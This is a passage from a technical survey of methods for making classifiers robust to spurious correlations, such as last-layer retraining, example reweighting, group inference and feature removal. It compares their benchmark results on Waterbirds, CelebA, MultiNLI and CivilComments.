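| Birds on gray only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained on perfectly matched backgrounds misclassified most of its worst group, yet it recognized birds on gray almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. The gray test is somewhat easier because, without backgrounds, the only groups left are the two classes. But it is easier in all four rows, and the results in the gray column hardly vary.

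It helps explain this that the networks' score for a whole photograph was close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone. On a mismatched photograph, the background's contribution can outweigh the bird's, and removing the background leaves the bird's in place.

Some of this knowledge of birds came from pretraining, since all four networks started from ImageNet weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the backbone from random weights instead, DFR reached only 53.9 percent on Waterbirds. It still reached 85.0 percent on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. The CelebA result is therefore better evidence that ordinary training on biased data can teach a network the core feature without pretraining.

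They also trained small networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed something harder, such as a car or a truck. When the halves agreed in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new last layer came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the shortcut. When they always agreed, the networks scored zero on images with conflicting halves, but a new last layer still did well on two of the three versions of the task.

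A control experiment weakens this last result. A backbone trained only on the zeros and ones, with a new last layer fitted to the full images, reached 92.1 percent accuracy when the bottom half showed clothing and 61.4 percent when it showed cars and trucks. These accuracies are comparable to those of the backbones trained with perfect agreement. High accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the backbone learned the core feature from the biased data, because features learned for another task may be good enough.

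### Benchmark results

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network to minimize its loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
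| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

DFR reduced the robustness gap from 23 points to 1 on Waterbirds and from 48 to 3 on CelebA. On the two text datasets, it removed slightly more than half of the gap. Average accuracy fell by four to five points on every dataset except MultiNLI, so part of the narrowing comes from lower accuracy on the large groups. This drop is expected because a head that does not use the shortcut loses a cue that usually predicts the correct label.

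The head should be fitted to examples that the backbone was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the backbone's training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7 percent on CelebA and 58.0 percent on CivilComments. The backbone had already fitted those minority examples, so their embeddings differed from those of new minority examples. Removing the minority groups, such as blond men in CelebA, from the backbone's training data and using them only for the head raised worst-group accuracy to 89.0 percent on CelebA and 66.5 percent on CivilComments.

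How best to balance the data is less clear. One can discard examples from the larger groups, as DFR does, or keep all examples and sample each group equally often. On CelebA's validation data, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3 percent by discarding and 67.7 percent by sampling. The max-margin theory in the previous section predicts that discarding does better, since removing majority examples can change the solution and reweighting them cannot. However, the two procedures also differed in optimizer and regularization. LaBonte and colleagues reached 87.0 percent with balanced sampling, so sampling alone can't account for a 20-point loss. Hill and colleagues also found that discarding works better on CelebA.

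In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on CelebA, retraining more of the network on the balanced set lowered worst-group accuracy, from 88.3 percent with the last layer alone to 83.0 percent with the last block of layers and 77.8 percent with all layers trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, training all layers from scratch gave 35.6 percent. A few hundred examples are far too few to train a backbone, though they are enough to fit a linear head.

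### What makes a backbone's features good?

DFR fits the same kind of head to any backbone, so it can also be used to compare backbones. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used it in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) to test whether group DRO produces better features than ERM or only a better last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 90.6 percent for group DRO with early stopping and 44.0 percent for ERM. After DFR, it was 91.1 percent and 89.4 percent. On Waterbirds, group DRO led by 22 points before DFR, and ERM led by one point afterward. Nearly all of group DRO's advantage was therefore in the last layer.

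The choice of pretrained model mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 image models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly in line with the model's average accuracy. The same held for satellite images but not for chest X-rays. This is useful because average accuracy can be measured without group labels. Before DFR, average accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy less well, and many of the Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20 percent whatever their average.

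The best model was ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. After DFR, it reached 97.2 percent on Waterbirds and 92.2 percent on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues saw no consistent difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. On MultiNLI, a pretrained BERT model reached 73.8 percent after DFR, compared with 45.4 percent for one trained from random weights.

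Regularization and training length mostly affected the original head. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it. On every dataset, five or fewer passes through the data were enough to learn nearly the best features. Longer training did little harm to those features, even when the network's own worst-group accuracy fell. A network can evidently rely more on a shortcut without losing the core feature. Data augmentation sometimes damaged the features. For example, blending pairs of satellite images during training lowered worst-group accuracy after DFR from 42 to 30 percent.

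These figures are lower bounds on what a linear head can achieve, because DFR does not always find the best one.

### Does retraining on imbalanced data help?

DFR requires a group label for each held-out example. LaBonte and colleagues tested how much of its benefit remains when the groups are unequal. On CelebA, they started with a balanced set of 92 people from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women, keeping the total constant. Across the four datasets, DFR kept an average of 67 percent of its gain over ERM with a quarter of the original worst-group examples (23 blond men on CelebA).

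They then dropped group labels and balanced only the classes, sampling blond and non-blond people equally often. In this comparison, ERM is also class-balanced and trained on the held-out data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Retraining, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Retraining, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
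| Retraining, balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Balancing the classes nearly matched balancing the groups on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and recovered part of the difference on CelebA. Going by the CelebA training counts, giving the two hair colors equal weight raises the share of blond men from about 0.9 to 2.9 percent but still leaves 16 blond women for every blond man. The MultiNLI classes are already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing.

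LaBonte and colleagues also split each dataset at random, using 95 percent for class-balanced ERM and 5 percent for class-balanced retraining. Compared with class-balanced ERM on the whole dataset, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three of the four datasets, with no extra data or labels. They called this a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since both parts of the split have the same imbalance.

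In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, re-examined the claim. Their first hypothesis was based on *neural collapse*, a tendency of long training to shrink each class's embeddings towards the class mean. Large groups dominate that mean, so the original head would be biased towards them. Held-out embeddings would not have collapsed, so a max-margin head fitted to them might treat the groups more equally.

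They measured collapse by comparing the spread of embeddings within classes with the spread between classes:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance between class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Under full collapse, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ approaches zero. It did not on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training, and its value was similar on training and held-out data. The margins did not support the hypothesis either, and Hill and colleagues rejected it. The correlation between a group's smallest held-out margin and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53, and the heads were still far from the max-margin solution.

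They then tested whether group balance could explain the gains. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1.0 in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. The ERM models used for comparison also received the held-out data. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. A Swin vision transformer showed the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA.

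The worst-group accuracies of the ERM and retrained models correlated at 0.9 or above on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on CelebA the correlation dropped to 0.35 at one of the five ratios. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups.

They attribute the "free lunch" mainly to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during ERM by sampling the rarer class more often, which can badly reduce a whole network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Class-balanced retraining then restored it to roughly the level of the best class-balanced ERM. On Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from the validation set, which has equal numbers of each bird on land and on water. That balance explains the Waterbirds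 results in the table, but not the gain that LaBonte and colleagues also reported with splits of the training set. A few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments still beat every ERM model.

### Weighting examples by the model's mistakes

If balance is what counts, a method without group labels has to find minority examples some other way. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) uses the ERM model's own errors. The method, AFR, retrains the last layer on held-out data with a weighted loss, in which example $i$ gets the weight

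$$\omega_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model gave to the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on examples on which the model did badly, while $\gamma = 0$ leaves only the class balancing.

Suppose that 95 of 100 waterbirds in the held-out set are on water, and the ERM model gives each of them a 0.95 probability of being a waterbird. It gives each of the five on land 0.2. At $\gamma = 4$, each bird on land gets $e^{4 \times (0.95 - 0.2)} = e^3 \approx 20$ times the weight of each bird on water. The five then have a total weight of about 100, compared with 95 for the others, so the groups are nearly balanced. In the paper's experiments on Waterbirds, the weights made the groups more equal over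 a broad range of $\gamma$.

The formula depends only on the model's errors, so it also gives extra weight to mislabeled photographs and to birds that are hard to recognize on any background. Minority examples that the model already classifies confidently get little extra weight. The max-margin argument against reweighting applies here too, so on separable data the example weights can affect the result only if training stops early or a penalty keeps the head's parameters small, and AFR does regularize the head.

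SELF, a method from LaBonte and colleagues, selects examples instead of weighting them. It compares the final ERM model with a copy saved earlier in training and picks the held-out examples on which the two models' predicted probabilities differ most. It needs class labels only for these examples, as few as 20, and fine-tunes the existing last layer on them. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0 percent on Waterbirds, 83.9 on CelebA, 79.1 on CivilComments and 70.7 on MultiNLI, close to the accuracy from balancing the groups.

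Picking the examples at random did surprisingly well, scoring 91.1, 80.2, 80.5 and 65.0 percent, although the CelebA result varied a lot between runs. Non-random selection therefore contributed less on some datasets than the comparison with ERM suggests.

Hill and colleagues count both methods as indirect ways of balancing groups. That seems right, but balance isn't the whole explanation. When LaBonte and colleagues selected the examples that the ERM model got most wrong, the selection also contained more examples from the worst groups, yet worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was only 62.7 percent. On MultiNLI, the head sometimes failed to fit any of the examples chosen this way, possibly because they were too difficult to learn without changing the backbone.

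### What balancing costs in group labels

Group DRO needs 162,770 group labels on CelebA for training alone. DFR uses the validation set, which has 19,867 images, and could use far fewer. Since the hair colors are already known, finding the 182 blond men requires gender labels for only the 3,056 blond people, or about 17 labels per man found. A few hundred labels for non-blond people would complete the balanced set. The labeling effort depends mainly on how rare the smallest group is within its class and how hard the attribute is to label. On MultiNLI, a search for negation words is enough to label the attribute.

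Most methods described as free of group labels still use some. LaBonte and colleagues choose the settings for SELF by worst-group accuracy on half of the validation set, though they report that one percent of its group labels is enough. They note that AFR also needs tuning, whereas class-balanced retraining worked without tuning and therefore needed no group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for tuning should also use them to train the head. Labeling the groups requires someone to have identified the shortcut first.

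### From fine-tuned to off-the-shelf backbones

Nearly all of these results come from backbones fine-tuned on the task and then frozen. Izmailov and colleagues also trained heads on balanced data using the same backbones before fine-tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Backbone | Off-the-shelf | Fine-tuned, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 92.9 |
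| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 |

On Waterbirds, a strong off-the-shelf backbone gains almost nothing from fine-tuning. The larger ImageNet collection used to pretrain it has many of the same kinds of birds among its classes, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Fine-tuning helps more on CelebA, where the best off-the-shelf backbone reached 88.3 percent, matching DFR with a fine-tuned ResNet-50, and the best fine-tuned backbone reached 92.2 percent.

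On MultiNLI, a balanced head on off-the-shelf BERT did little better than guessing among three classes. A linear head on the same embeddings could detect negation words, with a worst-group accuracy of 69.9 percent for BERT-Base, so this shortcut was much easier to read from the embeddings than the relation between the sentences. Balancing the data cannot make up for a linear head's inability to find the core feature. These results may not hold for current language models, since the ones tested are several years old.

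Balancing should help a probe on an off-the-shelf backbone for the same reason it helps after fine-tuning, provided the core feature is present. The DINOv2 results on CelebA from Octadion and colleagues fit this, since a head trained with group labels did far better on the worst group than an ordinary probe. An off-the-shelf backbone also has the advantage that it was never fitted to the task's training set, so the balanced examples can come from that set. For CelebA, that would allow 1,387 people per group instead of 182. With such a backbone, retraining on unbalanced held-out data is the same as training an ordinary probe on less data.

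Fine-tuning the whole network on a small balanced set is sometimes better than freezing the backbone and training only the head. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the balanced validation data, without using the biased training set. On Waterbirds this reached 89.3 percent, about the same as the balanced head on the frozen backbone. On CelebA it reached 84.4 percent, 11 points higher than with the frozen backbone.

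## Can a head be made robust without group labels?

AFR avoids group labels in training by giving extra weight to the examples that a network fine-tuned on the task gets wrong. An off-the-shelf backbone has not been fine-tuned on the task, so the errors have to come from something that takes less compute, such as zero-shot classification, a clustering of the embeddings or a small head. Like AFR, most methods that get errors this way still use group labels in the validation data to choose their settings.

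### Contrastive adapting

Contrastive adapting, from Zhang and Ré, trains the usual two-matrix adapter to move photographs towards others of the same class as well as towards their class sentence:

1. Predict a class for every training example with zero-shot classification.
2. Take each example with a wrong prediction as an *anchor*.
3. For each anchor, draw $P$ *positives* at random from the examples of its class with correct predictions.
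4. Find the anchor's nearest neighbors in other classes and draw $M$ *negatives* from them.
5. Update the adapter on the contrastive loss below, then on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and repeat.

With $\hat f(u)$ as the adapted embedding scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss for an anchor $u$ is

$$\ell(u) = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \log \frac{e^{\hat f(u)^\top \hat f(p)/\tau}}{e^{\hat f(u)^\top \hat f(p)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\hat f(u)^\top \hat f(m)/\tau}}$$

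where $p$ runs over the positives and $m$ over the negatives. Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on land, with a similarity of 0.5 to a waterbird on water and 0.9 to a landbird on land. With only these two and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{4}) \approx 4.02$. If training swaps the two similarities, it falls to about 0.02.

The positives bring the embeddings of a class's groups together, and the negatives push the anchor away from birds that look similar only because of the forest behind them. The cross-entropy loss keeps the embeddings close to the class sentences, which the classifier uses for its predictions. This loss would otherwise mostly reflect the majority groups and could undo the contrastive step, so Zhang and Ré repeat the wrongly predicted examples of each class until there are as many of them as correctly predicted ones.

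Two of these steps worked differently on Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré drew negatives from the 4,096 nearest neighbors, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. The pool therefore contained the whole other class, and the negatives were not especially close to the anchor. For the initial predictions on both Waterbirds and CelebA, they used K-means clustering with one cluster per class instead of zero-shot classification with class sentences, because clustering gave better worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

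Clusters may have worked because CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds separate by background more than by bird, as You, Min and colleagues found when they plotted the embeddings in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024). Two clusters would then mostly divide land from water, and the photographs whose cluster does not match their label would be the minority groups.

The table compares contrastive adapting with a linear probe that Zhang and Ré trained on balanced data. They inferred the groups from the same initial predictions for both methods. They balanced the probe's data in two ways, by discarding examples or by repeating them, and the table gives the better of the two results. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

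| Dataset | CLIP backbone | Balanced probe, inferred groups | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 63.9 (91.8) | 83.7 (89.4) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 65.9 (96.1) | 86.9 (96.2) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 89.6 (91.8) | 90.0 (90.7) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 83.7 (91.2) | 84.6 (90.4) |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 46.7 (89.4) | 62.0 (90.9) |
| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 84.0 (98.5) | 80.0 (97.5) |
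| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 45.0 (75.0) | 60.7 (80.9) |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 85.5 (96.6) | 82.2 (96.1) |

On CelebA, the balanced probe does almost as well as the contrastive adapter, so most of the gain comes from finding the minority groups, not from the contrastive loss. On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter leads by about 20 points. Some of that lead may come from using an adapter instead of a probe, since adapters also did better than probes on Waterbirds with ERM.

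The ordinary ERM adapter beats contrastive adapting on the other two datasets. With ResNet-50, it reached 70.7 percent on Living-17 (against 62.0) and 68.8 percent on CIFAR-10.02 (against 60.7), and it was also ahead with ViT-L/14. Zhang and Ré suggest that contrastive adapting suits data with spurious correlations and ERM adapters suit balanced groups, but the groups in CIFAR-10.02 are not balanced. A more important factor may be that errors on these datasets are weak evidence of an image's group. Zero-shot classification can also fail because of a poorly worded class sentence or a blurred image, and repeating such examples adds weight to hard images, whatever their group.

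Contrastive adapting needs little data. With 100 Waterbirds training images, only one of them from the smallest group, it raised worst-group accuracy by 20.8 points over zero-shot classification.

*Feature recalibration*, from You and colleagues, uses a similar loss, but its anchors are the training examples that CLIP's last projection layer misclassifies after training with ERM. Each anchor's positives are 16 correctly classified examples of the same class and a running average of such examples. Its negatives are 16 random examples from other classes; using nearest neighbors instead worked no better. Because the anchors may be too few to train on alone, a second loss over the whole training set also pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 76.9 to 69.7 percent with ResNet-50.

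With CLIP's ViT-L/14, feature recalibration reached 88.2 percent on Waterbirds and 84.8 percent on CelebA, about level with contrastive adapting. With ResNet-50 it reached 76.9 and 73.7 percent, well below Zhang and Ré's figures for contrastive adapting. You et al. nevertheless report that recalibration beats contrastive adapting on both backbones, because contrastive adapting with ResNet-50 reached only 69.9 and 64.0 percent in their own run.

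Using the head's errors in place of group labels worked less well on chest X-rays, where the groups combine race and gender. With ResNet-50, feature recalibration reached a worst-group accuracy of 54.4 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for group DRO, which uses the true groups. On Waterbirds, feature recalibration had slightly outperformed group DRO. A head can misclassify an X-ray for many reasons unrelated to race or gender, so its errors may not separate these groups well.

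### Inferring groups with a biased classifier

If errors are to reveal the groups, the classifier that makes them should rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, make one that does, by removing the class information from its input. Their method, PPA, works as follows:

1. **Project.** Put the text embeddings of the $K$ class names in the rows of a matrix $Z$. Multiply every image embedding by $\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$, which removes the part that lies along the class names. Train a linear classifier on what is left, with a correction for class frequency.
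2. **Infer the groups.** Split each class into the examples that this biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Two classes give four inferred groups.
3. **Probe.** Train a new linear classifier on the original embeddings to predict the inferred group instead of the class.
4. **Aggregate.** Add up the weight vectors of the groups in each class, and use the sum as the weight vector for that class.

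Step 1 relies on omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a relevant feature, correlated features take over part of its weight. Without the directions for "waterbird" and "landbird", the background is the best remaining clue. Zhu and colleagues prove this effect for linear regression, provided the spurious feature is positively correlated with the removed contribution after accounting for the remaining features.

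On Waterbirds with CLIP's ResNet-50, the biased classifier misclassified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these made up 44 percent of its errors. The zero-shot classifier misclassified 26 of the 56, which made up 16 percent of its errors. Zhu and colleagues present the zero-shot figures as describing contrastive adapting, although Zhang and Ré used clusters on Waterbirds.

Step 3 corrects for how common each group is. If $h_g$ is the score for group $g$ and $\hat\beta_g$ is its share of the training data, the loss for an example from inferred group $g$ is

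$$-\log \frac{\exp(h_g + \tau \log \hat\beta_g)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(h_{g'} + \tau \log \hat\beta_{g'})}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. During training, the added term accounts for the group's frequency, so $h_g$ doesn't have to. The term is removed at test time, and with $\tau = 1$ the scores treat all groups as equally common. Suppose a classifier without the correction gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of being a landbird on land and 0.1 of being a waterbird on land. These groups make up 73 and 1.2 percent of the Waterbirds training data. Dividing each probability by its group's share gives about 1.2 and 8.6, so waterbird on land now scores about seven times as high.

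### Is adding the group scores optimal?

Zhu and colleagues claim that this procedure gives the best possible classifier for *balanced group error*, the average of the error rates of all groups. The claim assumes that the true groups are known and that the group classifier has learned their exact probabilities. PPA meets neither assumption exactly, and the argument also has a gap. The correct rule, which their proof derives, is to choose the class with the largest

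$$\sum_{g \text{ in class } y} s_g, \qquad s_g = \frac{P(g \mid u)}{\beta_g}$$

where $\beta_g$ is the true share of group $g$. PPA adds the scores $h_g$, which are logarithms of $s_g$ up to a constant. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the $s_g$, and the class with the largest product need not have the largest sum. The last step of the proof overlooks this by treating an exponential as proportional to its exponent.

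For example, suppose that after the correction the four groups have these probabilities:

| | On water | On land | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.0072 |
| Landbird | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.0162 |

The optimal answer is "waterbird", with a probability of 0.73, but PPA would answer "landbird".

The two rules agree when each $s_g$ is the product of one factor for the bird and one for the background. Both classes then contain the same background factors, which cancel out of the comparison. Waterbirds should roughly meet this condition, because its birds and backgrounds come from separate photographs. There is less reason to expect the same of hair color and gender in real portraits.

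PPA still works well in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested its components with CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of photographs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Projection, no frequency correction | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
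| Frequency correction, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Full PPA | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| True group labels with frequency correction | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

The frequency correction accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds. The projection matters most on CelebA, where it adds 21 points. True group labels would add at most 2.5 points to the full PPA method, so the inferred groups are good enough on these datasets. With ViT-L/14, PPA reached 87.2 percent on Waterbirds, 90.4 on CelebA and 94.8 on MetaShift.

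PPA's lead over earlier methods depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues call feature recalibration the previous best, and with ResNet-50 PPA beats it by 7.4 points on Waterbirds and 17.4 on CelebA. PPA beats Zhang and Ré's original figures for contrastive adapting by only 0.6 and 1.1 points. On Living-17 with ResNet-50, PPA reached 65.0 percent, the best result in a comparison that left out the ERM adapter, which had done better.

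Once the training procedure accounted for the groups, training more weights hardly changed the results. Full fine-tuning reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.7 percent on Waterbirds, 91.8 percent on CelebA and 89.5 percent on MetaShift, all within 1.3 points of the linear probe. A two-layer network did no better than the linear probe.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the inferred groups of some training examples with random ones, worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as they changed fewer than 10 percent of the examples. Real mistakes may do more harm because they are not random. A biased classifier could consistently miss one kind of minority example, and the correction would then treat those examples as part of the majority. The first step also depends on how well the text encoder represents the classes. Zhu and colleagues warn that it may not represent a specific illness well enough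 for the method to remove that illness from the embedding of an X-ray.

### Removing a direction named in text

PPA removes the class from the embeddings to make a classifier worse. Text can also serve to remove the shortcut and make a classifier better. If $q$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for the background, such as the scaled difference between the text embeddings for "water" and "land", then

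$$v' = v - (q^\top v)\,q$$

is the embedding $v$ without that direction. This needs no training examples. A person's description of the shortcut replaces the group labels.

Zhu and colleagues include a method of this kind, Orth-Cali, which removes biased directions from the embeddings of the class sentences. With ResNet-50, it raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 54.2 to 74.0 percent on Waterbirds and from 55.0 to 82.2 percent on CelebA, but it lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.4 to 78.7 percent. With ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points on both datasets. It made almost no difference on MetaShift.

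A likely risk is that the named direction also carries the core feature. If "waterbird" and "water" have nearly the same text embedding, as in Setlur and colleagues' model of pretraining, removing "water" would also remove much of "waterbird". If the user names the wrong shortcut, the real one stays in the embedding.

Naming the shortcut in each class's text prompt is simpler but less reliable. Zhang and Ré tried prompts such as "a waterbird on a land background". With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6 to 55.9 percent on Waterbirds but fell from 74.0 to 70.8 percent on CelebA. With ViT-L/14, it rose by less than two points on Waterbirds and by ten points on CelebA.

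In May 2026, Zaazou and Thomas proposed removing the background with images instead of words. They first showed that CLIP and SigLIP 2 represent a scene roughly as an object plus a background. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of the object and the background. The cosine similarity averaged 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 for DINOv2.

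The method, BAP, pastes each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averages the resulting embeddings. The average keeps the object, while the background parts blend into roughly the same vector for every object and so can't help tell classes apart. BAP then trains the image encoder to give the object this averaged embedding on any new background. It freezes the encoder only after this training, so the backbone is not off-the-shelf, and then trains an ordinary ERM probe. But the encoder never trains on the task's biased data, and one trained encoder can serve several tasks with the same kind of object.

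On the version of Waterbirds where every training background matches the bird, worst-group accuracy was 91.8 percent with CLIP and 92.7 percent with SigLIP 2, compared with below 25 percent for ordinary probes on the original encoders. The method's results were nearly the same when 95 percent of backgrounds matched. To check whether the random backgrounds alone explained the gain, Zaazou and Thomas trained a CLIP encoder on the same composites with an ordinary classification loss. It reached 82.7 percent at 95 percent matching and 71.4 percent at 100 percent.

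The Waterbirds test suits BAP unusually well because BAP's composites use the same bird and scene collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds. On natural photographs of birds in unusual places, BAP still improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over probes on the original encoders.

BAP needs a small number of cut-out objects, and the cutouts can be imperfect. With 50 objects and enough backgrounds for each, performance stayed within 3 percent of the full version. Rough masks lowered performance by about one or two points, and plain rectangles around the birds lowered it by about nine. A more serious problem is that BAP assumes the shortcut is the background, so it cannot help on CelebA, where gender and hair are both part of the person. It also makes the encoder worse at recognizing scenes.

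### Removing coordinates linked to errors

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use errors to find misleading coordinates instead of minority examples. For each class $y$ and each coordinate $i$ of the embedding, they compute

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}(|u_i| : \text{misclassified}) - \text{median}(|u_i| : \text{correct})$$

over held-out examples of the class. If $\delta_i^y$ is positive for any class, the method sets that coordinate to zero for all examples. It then retrains the last layer on class-balanced data. For example, a coordinate that responds to water will usually be large for misclassified landbirds, which are mostly on water, and small for the others.

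NeuronTune also selects models without using group labels. It sums the absolute values of all the $\delta_i^y$ and selects models with a high total, because their misleading and useful coordinates are easier to tell apart.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 or BERT on each task before freezing it. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Finding misleading coordinates | Retraining the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
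|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none removed | training data | 82.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| training data | training data | 78.0 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 80.0 |
| validation data | training data | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
| half the validation data | other half | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |

Errors on the training data are a poor substitute for group labels here, because a fine-tuned network has already memorized much of that data and its few remaining errors are little help in identifying the shortcut. Removing coordinates gives the clearest gains on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CivilComments, it adds only about one point to class-balanced retraining. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining on held-out data had already reached 92.6 percent.

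Removing the misleading coordinates completely, rather than just shrinking them, also matters. On CelebA, multiplying them by 0.2 gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.5 percent, about the same as leaving them alone (73.0), while setting them to zero gave 87.3. That makes sense because the retrained layer can cancel a factor of 0.2 by making the weight five times as large, but no weight can restore a coordinate that has been set to zero.

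The method can also remove the core feature. If the network misclassifies landbirds because they look like waterbirds, a coordinate for webbed feet might be larger in those errors than in the correctly classified landbirds. NeuronTune would then remove it for both classes. Zheng and colleagues argue that, in a well-defined task, a coordinate that is misleading for one class cannot be a core feature of another, but this example suggests that it can. The method is safest when most errors come from the shortcut. The Waterbirds validation set makes this more likely because half of its birds are on the wrong background.

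### Using a few examples from the target data

*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaces group labels with a few examples from the data the classifier will be used on, labeled only by class. If waterbirds are as common on land as on water there, the head can learn from even a random sample that the background doesn't predict the bird.

A linear head on 1,024 numbers can fit a few dozen examples in too many ways. Chen and colleagues therefore first use the large original training set, the *source*, to choose a handful of useful directions. They find the direction that best predicts the label, then the best one perpendicular to it, and so on up to $d$ directions. A shortcut may dominate the first direction, but later ones have to be based on other clues. They then project the target examples onto these directions and fit a linear head to the resulting $d$ numbers.

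Their theorem gives a bound on how much worse this head is than the best possible linear classifier on the target. Up to constants, the bound is

$$\big\|(I - \Pi_d)\,w^*\big\| + \frac{\sqrt d + B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt M}$$

where $w^*$ is the best classifier, $\Pi_d$ projects onto the $d$ chosen directions, $M$ is the number of target examples, $B$ limits the size of the loss and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the part of $w^*$ that the chosen directions miss. The second comes from having few examples. With 64 examples, $\sqrt{d/M}$ is 4 for all 1,024 coordinates and only 0.25 for four directions.

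The best $d$ therefore depends on the shift. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 20 features, a few directions worked best for small shifts, while the largest shift needed all 20. If the source data lead the method to drop the core feature, adding target examples won't restore it. A very small target sample can also miss the groups that matter.

In experiments on four datasets, Project and Probe used 4 to 256 target examples and improved accuracy by 5 to 15 percent over earlier methods, including ordinary probing. These gains are in average accuracy on each target, with a separate head for each one, so they don't show that any single head works well for all groups.

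### Which methods use no group labels at all?

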